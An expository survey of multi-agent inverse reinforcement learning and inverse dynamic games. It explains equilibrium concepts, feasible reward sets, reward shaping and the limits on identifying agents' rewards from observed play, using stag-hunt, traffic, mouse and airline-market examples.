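# Inferring rewards from the behaviour of interacting agents: multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning and inverse dynamic games

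## The problem: from observed interaction to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a taxi driver, a mouse, a robot or a piece of software. Its goal is represented by a reward, a number that scores each situation or action. IRL searches for a reward that would account for the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Control engineers pose the same problem in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so agents minimise them.

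Much of the behaviour that people want to explain involves interaction with others. A driver who brakes on a motorway may like driving slowly or may expect the car alongside to cut in, and the observed braking is the same either way. The aim of multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and of its counterpart in control theory, the inverse dynamic game, is to infer each agent's reward when each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

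### A single agent

The usual model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

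*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) illustrates this with a car merging onto a busy road. The actions are braking and accelerating, and a hand-written reward might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that takes it further away. In IRL, the MDP comes without that reward but with recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the task is to find the reward that best explains them.

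More than one reward can best explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. The zero reward explains a careful driver and a reckless one equally well. More data does not resolve this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that it remains even for an observer with perfect information about the optimal behaviour. A method therefore needs some further principle for choosing among rewards.

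The most influential such principle comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each state by features, such as road type and speed limit, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. If $f_\zeta$ stands for the features added up along a trajectory ζ, the probability of that trajectory is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}.$$

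A trajectory's probability thus grows exponentially with its total reward, so one extra unit makes it about 2.7 times as likely and three extra units about 20 times as likely. Among all distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, this one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no preference beyond those the features imply. The formula applies when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities and accept an approximation. Under the zero reward, all trajectories are now equally likely, so a driver who keeps choosing the motorway is evidence against it. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

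The expense lies in Z(θ), the normalising sum, which runs over every trajectory the agent could have taken. With two choices at each step, thirty steps already allow more than a billion trajectories, and each adjustment of θ changes every term. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end of the journey:

$$Z_a(s) = e^{r(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Z(s'), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a Z_a(s).$$

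Here $Z(s)$ sums over all the ways of continuing from state s, so the computation grows with the number of states and time steps rather than the number of paths. The ratio $Z_a(s)/Z(s)$ is the probability of choosing action a in state s. This works if the transition probabilities are known and the states are few enough to list. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) note in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Z is intractable when the states and actions are numerous or continuous and the dynamics are unknown.

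The model does well on problems that suit it. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. For journeys not used in the fitting, the model's most probable route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for the fastest route. Travel time alone therefore explains much of the drivers' choice of route.

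A model's predictions depend on where it puts the noise. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. A model with noise in each choice splits the probability evenly at the first fork and again at the second, so the separate route gets a half and the two that share a road get a quarter each. The standard noisy choice rule in game theory, which reappears below, also puts noise in each choice.

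### Adding the others

A Markov game is an MDP with several agents. The agents act at once, their joint action (the list of everyone's actions) influences the next state, and each agent receives its own reward, which may depend on the others' actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as the "stochastic game", and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game.

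*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* contains a very small example. Two players repeatedly choose whether to give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other receives a benefit, which is larger in the first of two states. Under one transition rule, the players are in the first state in the next round only if both have just cooperated. Someone who watches a player cooperate under this rule cannot immediately tell whether the player cares about the other's benefit or wants to keep the game in the first state.

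The dynamic game is the control-theory version. In *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) use the example of five cars on a highway. The state is a vector of positions and velocities, each driver's input is a continuous quantity such as acceleration, and a known equation of motion determines the next state from the current state and every driver's input. Each driver's cost is the sum over time of penalties for things like straying from a preferred speed or coming too close to another car. A dynamic game in continuous time is called a differential game.

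A dynamic game also has to specify what the players know when they act. An open-loop strategy depends only on the initial state, so a driver chooses the whole sequence of accelerations at the start. A feedback strategy is a rule that responds to the current state, such as "ease off whenever the gap falls below twenty metres". The two can lead to different behaviour even when the costs are the same. Suppose a driver edges towards a gap in the next lane. If the neighbour follows a feedback rule, edging over changes the state and may cause the neighbour to drop back, which can make the manoeuvre worthwhile. In an open-loop analysis, the neighbour's inputs are held fixed while the driver evaluates the manoeuvre, so it has to be worthwhile without that response. An observer who assumes the wrong type of strategy can therefore mistake a tactic for a preference. Peters and colleagues use open-loop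 strategies, partly because they are easier to compute, and argue that they capture real interaction reasonably well when players keep replanning.

### What it means to play well

A single agent plays well if it maximises value. With several agents, this definition is not enough, because each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Game theory uses equilibrium concepts instead, and the rewards an observer infers depend on which concept the observer assumes.

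A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Writing $V^i$ for the value to agent i and $\pi^{-i}$ for everyone else's policies, the condition is

$$V^i(\pi^{i*}, \pi^{-i*}) \ge V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i*}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi^i.$$

The stag hunt, which Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use, is a convenient example. Two hunters each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. With illustrative numbers (the first in each cell is the row player's reward):

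| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is another, since a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0. In a third, each independently hunts stag with probability 3/4, which makes the other indifferent between stag and hare. Freihaut and Ramponi stress that different Nash equilibria can have different values. This cannot happen with optimal policies in the single-agent case, since they are all equally good by definition.

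A correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that agents choose independently. For example, two drivers meet at a crossing, where going alone is worth 1, waiting 0 and a collision −10. A traffic light picks one of them at random to go. The driver with the red light would crash by going and the driver with the green light would lose 1 by waiting, so neither gains by disobeying. Each driver goes half the time and they never collide, whereas drivers who each went half the time independently would collide at a quarter of their meetings. Yu and colleagues mention results showing that many decentralised learning rules settle into correlated equilibria rather than the narrower Nash equilibria. This is a reason to consider correlated equilibria when the observed agents learned their behaviour from one another.

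Both concepts assume that agents never make mistakes, which is a problem for inference because a single mistake in the data is then impossible under the true rewards. A quantal response equilibrium allows for noise. In its logistic form, each agent chooses action $a_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R_i(s, a_i)}$, where $R_i$ is the return it can expect from that action given the other agents' play, which is also noisy. The inverse temperature λ controls the noise. At zero the agents choose at random, and as λ grows they approach perfect optimisation. In the stag hunt with λ = 1, the only such equilibrium has each hunter choosing stag about 6 percent of the time. When a partner chooses stag that rarely, stag is worth 0.24 on average and hare 3, and the exponential rule converts that gap back into a 6 percent chance of choosing stag. With λ = 4, there is also an equilibrium in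 which both choose stag 97 percent of the time, so the additional noise at λ = 1 eliminates a cooperative equilibrium that both hunters would prefer.

### Running the game backwards

The forward problem is to compute an equilibrium from every driver's rewards, which gives the trajectories. The inverse problem is to infer the rewards from observed trajectories. Neither problem has a unique solution in general. The stag hunt's rewards are compatible with hunting stag and with hunting hare, and any given record of play is compatible with many different rewards. The forward problem is also hard to solve, and an inverse method that tests candidate rewards by solving the game has to solve it again for each candidate.

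The observer must also specify what counts as rational play before inferring rewards. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that agents with separate rewards require an equilibrium concept, whereas an MDP requires only maximisation. In the stag hunt, the choice of equilibrium concept changes the inferred reward. Suppose two hunters each choose stag in 75 percent of a long series of independent hunts, and the observer knows every reward in the table except A, the value of a shared stag. Under Nash equilibrium, hunters who mix must be indifferent between stag and hare, so 0.75 × A = 3 and A is 4. Under quantal response equilibrium, three-to-one odds mean that the expected reward from stag exceeds that from hare by (ln 3)/λ, so A must be greater than 4.

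| Assumption about the hunters | Inferred value of a shared stag |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.00 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 2 | 4.73 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 5.46 |
| Noisy choice with λ = 1, each certain that the other will hunt stag | 4.10 |

The data are the same in every row, and more hunting under the same conditions would not let the observer determine which row is correct.

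The last row is not an equilibrium, because the hunters are wrong about each other. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around this point. It separates an agent's reward from its belief about what the others will do, and treats equilibrium as the restriction that these beliefs match how the others actually behave. A different restriction gives "level-k" reasoning, in which each agent assumes the others think one step less deeply than it does.

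Inferring each agent's reward separately, with the other agents treated as part of its environment, still imposes the Nash condition, one agent at a time. An observer who looks for a reward that makes the agent's policy optimal assumes that the agent knows how the others behave and responds to them as well as possible.

### Two routes to the same problem

The problem first arose in control theory, where Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal, and answered for linear systems with a quadratic cost and a single control variable. Kalman started from the control law itself, whereas later work on inverse optimal control used recorded trajectories, generally smooth ones from systems whose equations the engineer knows. Ng and Russell (2000) brought the question to machine learning in *Algorithms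 for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised the set of all rewards for which a policy is optimal in an MDP. Later work in this branch mostly used discrete states and actions. Classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, takes the transition probabilities as given, although people often associate the branch with unknown dynamics. Only later methods let the learner try actions out instead. Control methods still typically differentiate the equations of motion, which a method that learns by trial cannot do.

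### What people want the rewards for

One use of inferred rewards is predicting what other drivers will do. With an estimate of how much a nearby driver minds slowing down, a self-driving car can forecast whether that driver will let it in, even in a traffic configuration it has never recorded. Peters and colleagues infer preferences such as desired speed and collision avoidance from observed interactions, but they test their method in simulations where the drivers do play the kind of game it assumes.

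Another purpose is to explain how animals or people behave in groups. Zhang and colleagues analysed pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone of an arena to get a reward. Over training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. The rewards inferred for leaders depended mainly on their own location, while those for followers rose steeply as the partner came close. Two mice arriving at the same spot may therefore have gone there for different reasons, and a model that only predicted their movements would not show this. The evidence is still thin. The study analysed five pairs, and the difference between leaders and followers at close range had a p-value of 0.026. To get an answer at all, the researchers also had to restrict the reward to depend only on the animals' positions and the distance between them. For much larger groups, such as flocks and crowds, some models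 replace the list of individuals with their distribution over states, called the mean field.

The use closest to the origins of IRL in machine learning is training agents without writing their rewards by hand. In a well-known single-agent case that Arora and Doshi recount, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Yu and colleagues argue that writing rewards by hand is harder with several agents, because each agent may have different goals and each new one adds another reward to tune. Copying the experts' actions directly would be simpler, but a copied policy can fail after even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, while a reward still specifies the goal. In a game, however, the reward does not specify which equilibrium to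 aim for, as in the example of the two hunters and their hares.

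## What observed play can and cannot reveal

Even after choosing an equilibrium concept, an observer still has many candidate rewards. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium, and the observer cannot narrow it further from behaviour alone.

### All the rewards that fit

Freihaut and Ramponi define the set for Markov games by holding the observed policies fixed and including every reward function that satisfies the Nash inequality for every agent, alternative policy and starting state. The inequality has to allow ties, because the equilibrium policy is itself one of the alternatives and cannot do better than itself. Their preprint of February 2025 used a strict inequality, which no reward can satisfy. The version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 corrects this.

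When the equilibrium is pure, meaning that each agent takes one definite action in each state, the set has an explicit formula. Write $a^{-i*}$ for the equilibrium actions of everyone except agent i. Then

$$R^i(s, a^i, a^{-i*}) = V^i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i*})\, V^i(s') - A^i(s, a^i).$$

Here $V^i$ can be any function of the state, and $A^i$ any function that is zero for the agent's equilibrium action and nonnegative for its other actions. $V^i$ is the agent's value at the equilibrium, and $A^i$ is what the agent loses by taking action $a^i$ once and then returning to its equilibrium policy. An observer can generate every feasible reward by varying these two functions.

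The formula covers only joint actions in which the other agents keep to the equilibrium. If another agent does something else, the reward can be anything, because the Nash condition never compares such outcomes. With five agents who have four actions each, every state has 1,024 joint actions, and the observed equilibrium restricts an agent's reward at four of them. (As Freihaut and Ramponi print it, the formula also fixes the reward at the remaining joint actions. That contradicts their own stag hunt example, in which those rewards are free.)

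### Reward shaping

Part of this freedom already exists with a single agent. Reward shaping adds $h(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,h(s')$ to an agent's reward, where h is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the amount subtracted for the next state cancels the amount added on arrival there, leaving only h of the starting state. Every joint policy therefore gains the same value from a given start, so comparisons between policies don't change, and neither do the Nash, correlated and quantal response equilibria. In a game, each agent's reward can have its own h. Linear-quadratic games, a standard case in control theory, have a related ambiguity in their cost matrices.

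The cooperation game from the previous section shows how misleading a shaped reward can be. Its players are in the better of two states only if both have just cooperated. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let h be 1 in the better state and 0 in the other. Shaping then adds 1 to a player's reward for every round in the better state and subtracts 0.9 every time both cooperate. The added 1 arrives one round after the subtraction, when discounting has reduced it to 0.9, so the two cancel exactly. A player who likes the better state and dislikes mutual cooperation can therefore behave exactly like one with neither preference.

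### What one equilibrium leaves open

The freedom peculiar to games is a bigger problem, because it can change which equilibria exist. Suppose an observer sees two hunters who always hunt stag. Their eight rewards need to satisfy only two inequalities, which ensure that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The table shows the stag hunt from the previous section alongside two other games that Freihaut and Ramponi use as examples of feasible rewards.

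| | Stag hunt | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Row stag, column hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Row hare, column stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure equilibria | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; either mismatch |

In the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so neither hunter needs to trust the other. In the second, the hunters can also settle on one hunting stag and the other hare, and the outcome to avoid is both hunting hare. New agents trained on the second set of rewards could therefore end up as a mismatched pair. In the real stag hunt, the agent hunting stag alone would then gain 3 by switching to hare. This gain is the pair's Nash gap, the most that any single agent could gain by deviating.

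The loss can be much larger when one choice has lasting effects. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a Markov game in which two players move once and then stay in the resulting state. Each receives 1 per round forever if their actions match, and nothing otherwise. A reward function can fit an observed matching equilibrium and still give 1 per round after a mismatch, which makes mismatching an equilibrium too. Agents trained on this reward function may mismatch and lose 1 in every future round, so the Nash gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and is about 100 when γ = 0.99.

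Freihaut and Ramponi state this result as a limit on any algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward, but their proof shows only one bad reward that such an algorithm might return. A reward can therefore fit the observed equilibrium and still be bad, though a good selection rule might still avoid such rewards. As one such rule, they suggest looking for a reward under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. They also define a smaller feasible set, containing only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. An observer could seldom use this set, because a group of players usually shows only one equilibrium, and computing the others is intractable in general.

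### Hunters who make mistakes

Noisy players occasionally take every action, so their behaviour gives some information about each one. In their preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi work through a noisy stag hunt in which each hunter gets A = 3 if both hunt stag and D = 1 if both hunt hare. A hunter gets B = 0 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and C = 0 for hunting stag alone. The hunters play a quantal response equilibrium with inverse temperatures of 0.5 and 1. The noisier hunter, at 0.5, hunts stag about 78 percent of the time, and the other about 89 percent.

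An observer who knows these frequencies and the inverse temperatures can work backwards. Under the logistic choice rule, the logarithm of a hunter's odds of choosing stag equals the inverse temperature times the expected advantage of stag over hare. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, that advantage is q(A − B) − (1 − q)(D − C). Assuming that the payoffs are the same for both hunters, their behaviour gives two equations:

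$$0.89\,(A-B) - 0.11\,(D-C) = \frac{\ln(0.78/0.22)}{0.5} \approx 2.53$$

$$0.78\,(A-B) - 0.22\,(D-C) = \frac{\ln(0.89/0.11)}{1} \approx 2.09$$

The solution is A − B ≈ 2.97 and D − C ≈ 1.03, and without rounding it would be exactly 3 and 1. The degenerate alternatives in the table above no longer fit. (The preprint gives B − A as 3 instead of −3, which would mean that a hunter prefers hare when the partner goes for stag. Its general formulas also divide by the noise parameter, whereas the example works only if 0.5 and 1 multiply the payoffs. Dividing would give stag frequencies of about 99.6 and 95 percent.)

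Only the differences can be recovered from behaviour. Suppose each hunter receives 10 more whenever the other hunts hare, so that C becomes 10 and D becomes 11. Neither hunter can influence their own bonus, so both behave as before. Yet they would now be far better off if both hunted hare, with 11 each instead of 3. Their behaviour shows how each responds to the other, but not which outcome is better for them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use inferred rewards to judge how well a group is doing.

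The two equations are also nearly the same. They differ only because the hunters choose stag with different frequencies, and that difference comes entirely from their inverse temperatures. If their inverse temperatures were equal, both hunters would choose stag equally often, and their behaviour would supply only one equation for two unknowns. Because the equations are so similar, a small error in an observed frequency can greatly change the estimate. If the observer records the noisier hunter's frequency as 79 percent instead of 78, the estimate of D − C rises from 1.0 to 2.3.

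### Whether noise makes the equilibrium unique

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to noisy play partly because they take it to have a unique equilibrium, which would mean the observer need not work out which of several equilibria the players had reached. Noisy play does not have a unique equilibrium in general. It does for the hunters above and, at any level of noise, in zero-sum matrix games (one-shot games in which one player's gain is the other's loss).

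Give both hunters an inverse temperature of 5 and leave the payoffs alone. In equilibrium they choose stag with the same probability p, which has to satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 5\,(4p - 1).$$

Three values of p do so: about 0.8 percent, about 17 percent and almost exactly 100 percent. When the two hunters have the same inverse temperature, the additional equilibria appear once it exceeds roughly 3.6. The equilibrium is therefore unique only if play is noisy enough or the game has special structure.

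The failure harms prediction more than inference. The log-odds equations hold at every quantal response equilibrium, so the observer can still infer the rewards from whichever one the players have reached. But agents given those rewards may settle on a different equilibrium. Observed play also becomes less informative as noise falls. Hunters who nearly always choose stag almost never face a partner who hunts hare, so their choices carry almost no information about D − C.

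Noisy play reliably covers alternative actions. In simulations on simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from noisy play introduced no new pure equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash play did.

### A reward averaged over the other player

The hunters' equations contain a general limit. Consider a Markov game with two players, whose policies are μ and ν, and let λ be the inverse temperature. At a quantal response equilibrium, player 1's reward satisfies

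$$\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mu(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_b \nu(b \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s').$$

An observer who knows the policies, the transition probabilities and the noise level can compute the right-hand side after choosing a function V, which plays the same role as in reward shaping. The left-hand side is player 1's reward for action a, averaged over the actions that player 2 takes, so the reward for a particular pair of actions never appears on its own. With ten states and five actions per player, player 1's reward has 250 entries, and the equation gives 50 conditions, ten of which are used to determine V.

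Player 1 chooses before seeing what player 2 does, so only the average over player 2's possible actions matters to the choice. With player 2's policy fixed, player 1 faces an ordinary MDP. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of reduction to split a problem with N agents into N single-agent problems. This saves a great deal of computation, but the reward inferred from each single-agent problem also reflects the other agents' habits. A reward inferred for a driver among cautious neighbours may therefore fail to predict the same driver's behaviour among aggressive ones, even though the driver's preferences have not changed.

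To extract the reward for one particular action b of player 2, the observer has to assume the rewards for all of player 2's other actions and then divide what is left by ν(b | s). If player 2 takes that action one time in a hundred, the division multiplies any error by a hundred. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the number of samples needed reflects this. It grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by sixteen. (The bound also grows exponentially with the number of agents.)

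Further assumptions about the reward can replace some of the missing information. One such assumption is that the reward is separable, $R(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b)$, so that each player's action contributes independently. For example, a driver's reward might be the sum of a preference about speed and an annoyance at being overtaken. Averaging $R_B$ over player 2's actions then adds the same amount to the expected reward of each of player 1's actions. In a one-shot game, player 1's choices therefore reveal the differences in $R_A$ in full and nothing about $R_B$. If the game is also zero-sum, player 2's choices reveal the differences in $R_B$, because player 2 tries to minimize the same reward.

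Knowing that a game is zero-sum is not enough to determine its payoffs from observed play. In a one-shot game with five actions per player, each player's behaviour gives four independent log-odds, eight in total, but the payoff matrix has 24 unknown differences. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features and derives a condition under which noisy play determines the weights. In the five-action game, the eight log-odds can determine at most eight weights.

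### What kind of variation helps

An observer can identify a single agent's reward up to a constant by watching the agent in two suitably different environments. In a game, both the rules that move the state and the other players' policies can vary. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that an observer who makes no assumptions about the form of the reward needs both kinds of variation, and they work out how much of each. They study firms that decide each period whether to enter a market, and assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise.

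Changing only the rivals' policies does not help distinguish a shaped reward from the original, because the shaping terms cancel under the same transition law (the probabilities of each next state) whatever the rivals do. Changing the transition law generally makes the two rewards distinguishable. In the cooperation game, suppose a new rule keeps the players in the better state regardless of their actions. A player whose shaped reward includes a 0.9 penalty for mutual cooperation no longer gets anything to offset it, and so cooperates less. The unshaped reward has no such penalty.

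Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that a change of opponent can substitute for a change of environment, because it alters the transitions a player faces. Their result requires the player's averaged reward to be the same against both opponents. This is reasonable if the player's reward does not depend directly on the opponent's actions, but hard to justify otherwise.

Changing only the transition law, however, does not remove the averaging problem. Suppose a firm's market has two states and its one rival either enters or stays out. The table shows an amount that one could add to the firm's reward, followed by its average under three policies of the rival.

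| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Added when the rival stays out | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Added when the rival enters | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Average if the rival enters with probability 0.2 (state 1) and 0.4 (state 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Average if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

On average, the addition is worth nothing in either state against the first rival policy and 0.4 in both states against the second. The firm cannot affect how much of the addition it collects in either case, so its behaviour stays the same under every possible transition law. Against the third policy, the addition shows in the firm's behaviour, because state 2 is now worth more than state 1 and the firm has a reason to steer towards it.

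The general count follows from the same reasoning. Let M be the number of states and B the number of combinations of rival actions. A reward that depends only on the state and the rivals' actions has MB entries, and it stays hidden as long as its average is equal across all states under every observed policy. Each policy therefore imposes M − 1 conditions, so E policies leave at least MB − (M − 1)E hidden dimensions. One dimension always remains, because nobody can detect a constant added to everything. Reducing the ambiguity to that constant requires

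$$E \ge \frac{MB - 1}{M - 1}.$$

With two states and a single rival who has two actions, at least three of the rival's policies are needed. Liu and Lin check this case numerically for a firm that also has two actions, so its reward has eight entries. Three rival policies under one transition law determine six dimensions of the reward. Adding a second law raises this to seven, leaving only the constant undetermined.

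The hidden addition in the table is separable, because it does not involve the firm's own action, and two opponent policies are not enough to detect it. The formula never gives fewer than three policies when the rival has a choice of actions, so no game can meet Freihaut and Ramponi's condition for identifying a separable reward up to a constant from two different opponent policies.

Assumptions about how rivals affect a firm's payoff can sharply reduce the number of distinct policies the observer needs. With five rivals who each either enter or stay out, in a market with at least 32 states, the observer needs 33 policies if the payoff can depend on the exact combination of rivals present. Seven are enough if each rival has its own separate effect, and three are enough if the payoff depends only on the number of active rivals, and does so linearly. Under either restriction, a single transition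 law can suffice, although the observer may then need more policies. The reduction is only as credible as the restriction, and the observed behaviour may not be rich enough to test it.

### Variation that is too small to use

These counts show whether an infinite record would determine the reward. With finite data, the policies must also differ enough to estimate it accurately. A rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three settings may satisfy the count but provide almost no usable information, just as the two hunters' similar frequencies made D − C hard to estimate.

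Liu and Lin show how quickly the information disappears as η, the spread of rivals' policies around a common baseline, shrinks. If a payoff component depends on one rival's action, its effect on the firm's behaviour shrinks in proportion to η. If it depends on two rivals jointly, such as an extra loss when both are present, its effect shrinks in proportion to η². This is because rivals who act on independent private information also randomise independently. Changing one rival's entry probability reveals that rival's average effect, but an observer can isolate the joint effect only when both probabilities change. With a tenth of the spread, the same precision takes about 100 times as much data for a single rival's effect and 10,000 times as much for a joint effect of two. Observing more transition laws does not improve these rates.

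Their simulations of a market with one rival follow this pattern. With 2,000 markets, as the spread of the rival's policies fell from 0.40 to 0.02, the width of the confidence interval for a payoff component that depended on the rival grew from 0.30 to 8.8. The width for a component that did not depend on the rival stayed between about 0.11 and 0.12.

Real data can be close to the bad end of that range. Liu and Lin examine how American Airlines' payoffs might depend on whether Southwest serves a route, using 2,204 quarterly observations on 241 routes where both carriers appear. Southwest is active in 95.4 percent of the observations, which leaves few without it for comparison. Liu and Lin try five ways of dividing the observations into states, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour varies no more than sampling noise would produce. In their main specification, the data determine 42 of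 the 47 dimensions required for complete identification.

Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American has a confidence interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, whereas American's observed behaviour spans only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much data. Liu and Lin present this as a diagnosis of the data and do not estimate how much Southwest affects American.

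This pooling assumes that the payoffs stay the same while the surroundings change. If two routes differ in profitability in ways the observer cannot see, the resulting difference in behaviour may look like a response to a rival. Collecting more varied routes increases the variation in policies but makes this assumption harder to believe.

### Noise levels and altruism

The calculations so far assume that the noise level is known, but it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Under the logistic rule, choices depend only on the product of the inverse temperature and the payoff differences. Payoff differences of 3 and 1 with an inverse temperature of 0.5 produce the same choices as differences of 1.5 and 0.5 with an inverse temperature of 1. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the noisier hunter is careless or has less at stake, and cannot compare the strength of the two hunters' preferences.

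An experimenter can separate the noise level from the scale of the payoffs by adding a payment of known size. Suppose the noisier hunter receives one extra unit for every hare, while the partner keeps choosing stag as often as before. The hunter's log-odds of choosing stag then fall by the inverse temperature. If the frequency drops from 78 to 68 percent, the inverse temperature is 0.5, and if it drops to 57 percent, it is 1. Once the inverse temperature is known, the observer can work out the scale of the payoffs in units of the payment. In recorded data without such a payment, the observer has to assume either the noise level or the size of some payoff.

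Rewards are also ambiguous when agents care about one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that emotions and affection often lead people to act against their underlying preferences, and they treat separating these influences from the preferences as a problem of multi-agent IRL. A small model shows why observing one group is not enough to do this. An agent can give up 1 unit so that its partner gains b. It attaches weight α to the partner's gain and gets enjoyment w from helping, whoever benefits. With an inverse temperature of 1, its log-odds of helping are w − 1 + αb.

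Suppose the help is worth b = 2 to the partner and the agent helps half the time. Then w + 2α = 1, which fits both an agent who enjoys helping (w = 1, α = 0) and one who values the partner's gain at half its own (w = 0, α = 0.5). If the same agent is then paired with someone to whom the help is worth 4, it still helps half the time if it merely enjoys helping, but 73 percent of the time if it is altruistic. Changing partners separates the two explanations only if the partners differ in how much they gain, and the observer has to know those gains or infer them from the partners' own behaviour. The agent must also be equally altruistic towards both partners, so a person who is kinder to friends than to strangers would mislead the observer.

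## Searching directly for rewards that make the observed play an equilibrium

The most direct way to infer rewards in a game is to solve for rewards under which no agent gains by deviating from the observed play. Many rewards satisfy this condition, so the method also needs a criterion for choosing among them.

### The inequalities

Take a one-shot game in which player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, and let p(a, b) be the observed frequency of each pair of actions. If the players are in a correlated equilibrium, player 1 cannot gain by taking some other action a′ whenever it would have taken a:

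$$\sum_b p(a,b)\,\big[R^1(a,b) - R^1(a',b)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } a \ne a'.$$

This gives m(m − 1) inequalities for player 1 and n(n − 1) for player 2. With five actions each, there are 40 inequalities on 50 unknown rewards. If a player never takes an action, the inequalities for that action reduce to 0 ≥ 0 and don't constrain the rewards.

For the two drivers who obey a traffic light, all four inequalities constrain the rewards. Each driver must prefer to go when the other waits and to wait when the other goes. The true rewards (1 for going alone, 0 for waiting, −10 for a collision) satisfy these inequalities, but they would also hold if a collision were worth −0.1.

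The inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards because the observed frequencies that multiply them are known. They stay linear in a Markov game if the observer knows the policies and the transition probabilities, since each agent's value is then a weighted sum of its rewards. The observer only needs to check deviations in one state at a time. In a game with ten states and two agents with five actions each, a pure equilibrium gives 80 inequalities on 500 unknown rewards.

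A reward of zero satisfies all these inequalities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, exclude it by requiring each player's payoff parameters to sum to one, and then pick a solution by a further criterion, such as having few nonzero parameters. They also suggest maximising the entropy of the parameters to avoid constant payoffs, but this would have the opposite effect because equal parameters have the greatest entropy.

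### Stronger assumptions about the players

Early methods narrowed the choice by assuming more about the agents. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, Natarajan and colleagues (2010) were the first to extend IRL to several agents, and they assumed that a central controller chose everyone's actions. Such a controller is a single decision-maker with a large set of actions, so there is no equilibrium condition to impose. Reddy and colleagues (2012) instead gave each agent its own reward and assumed that the global state was known.

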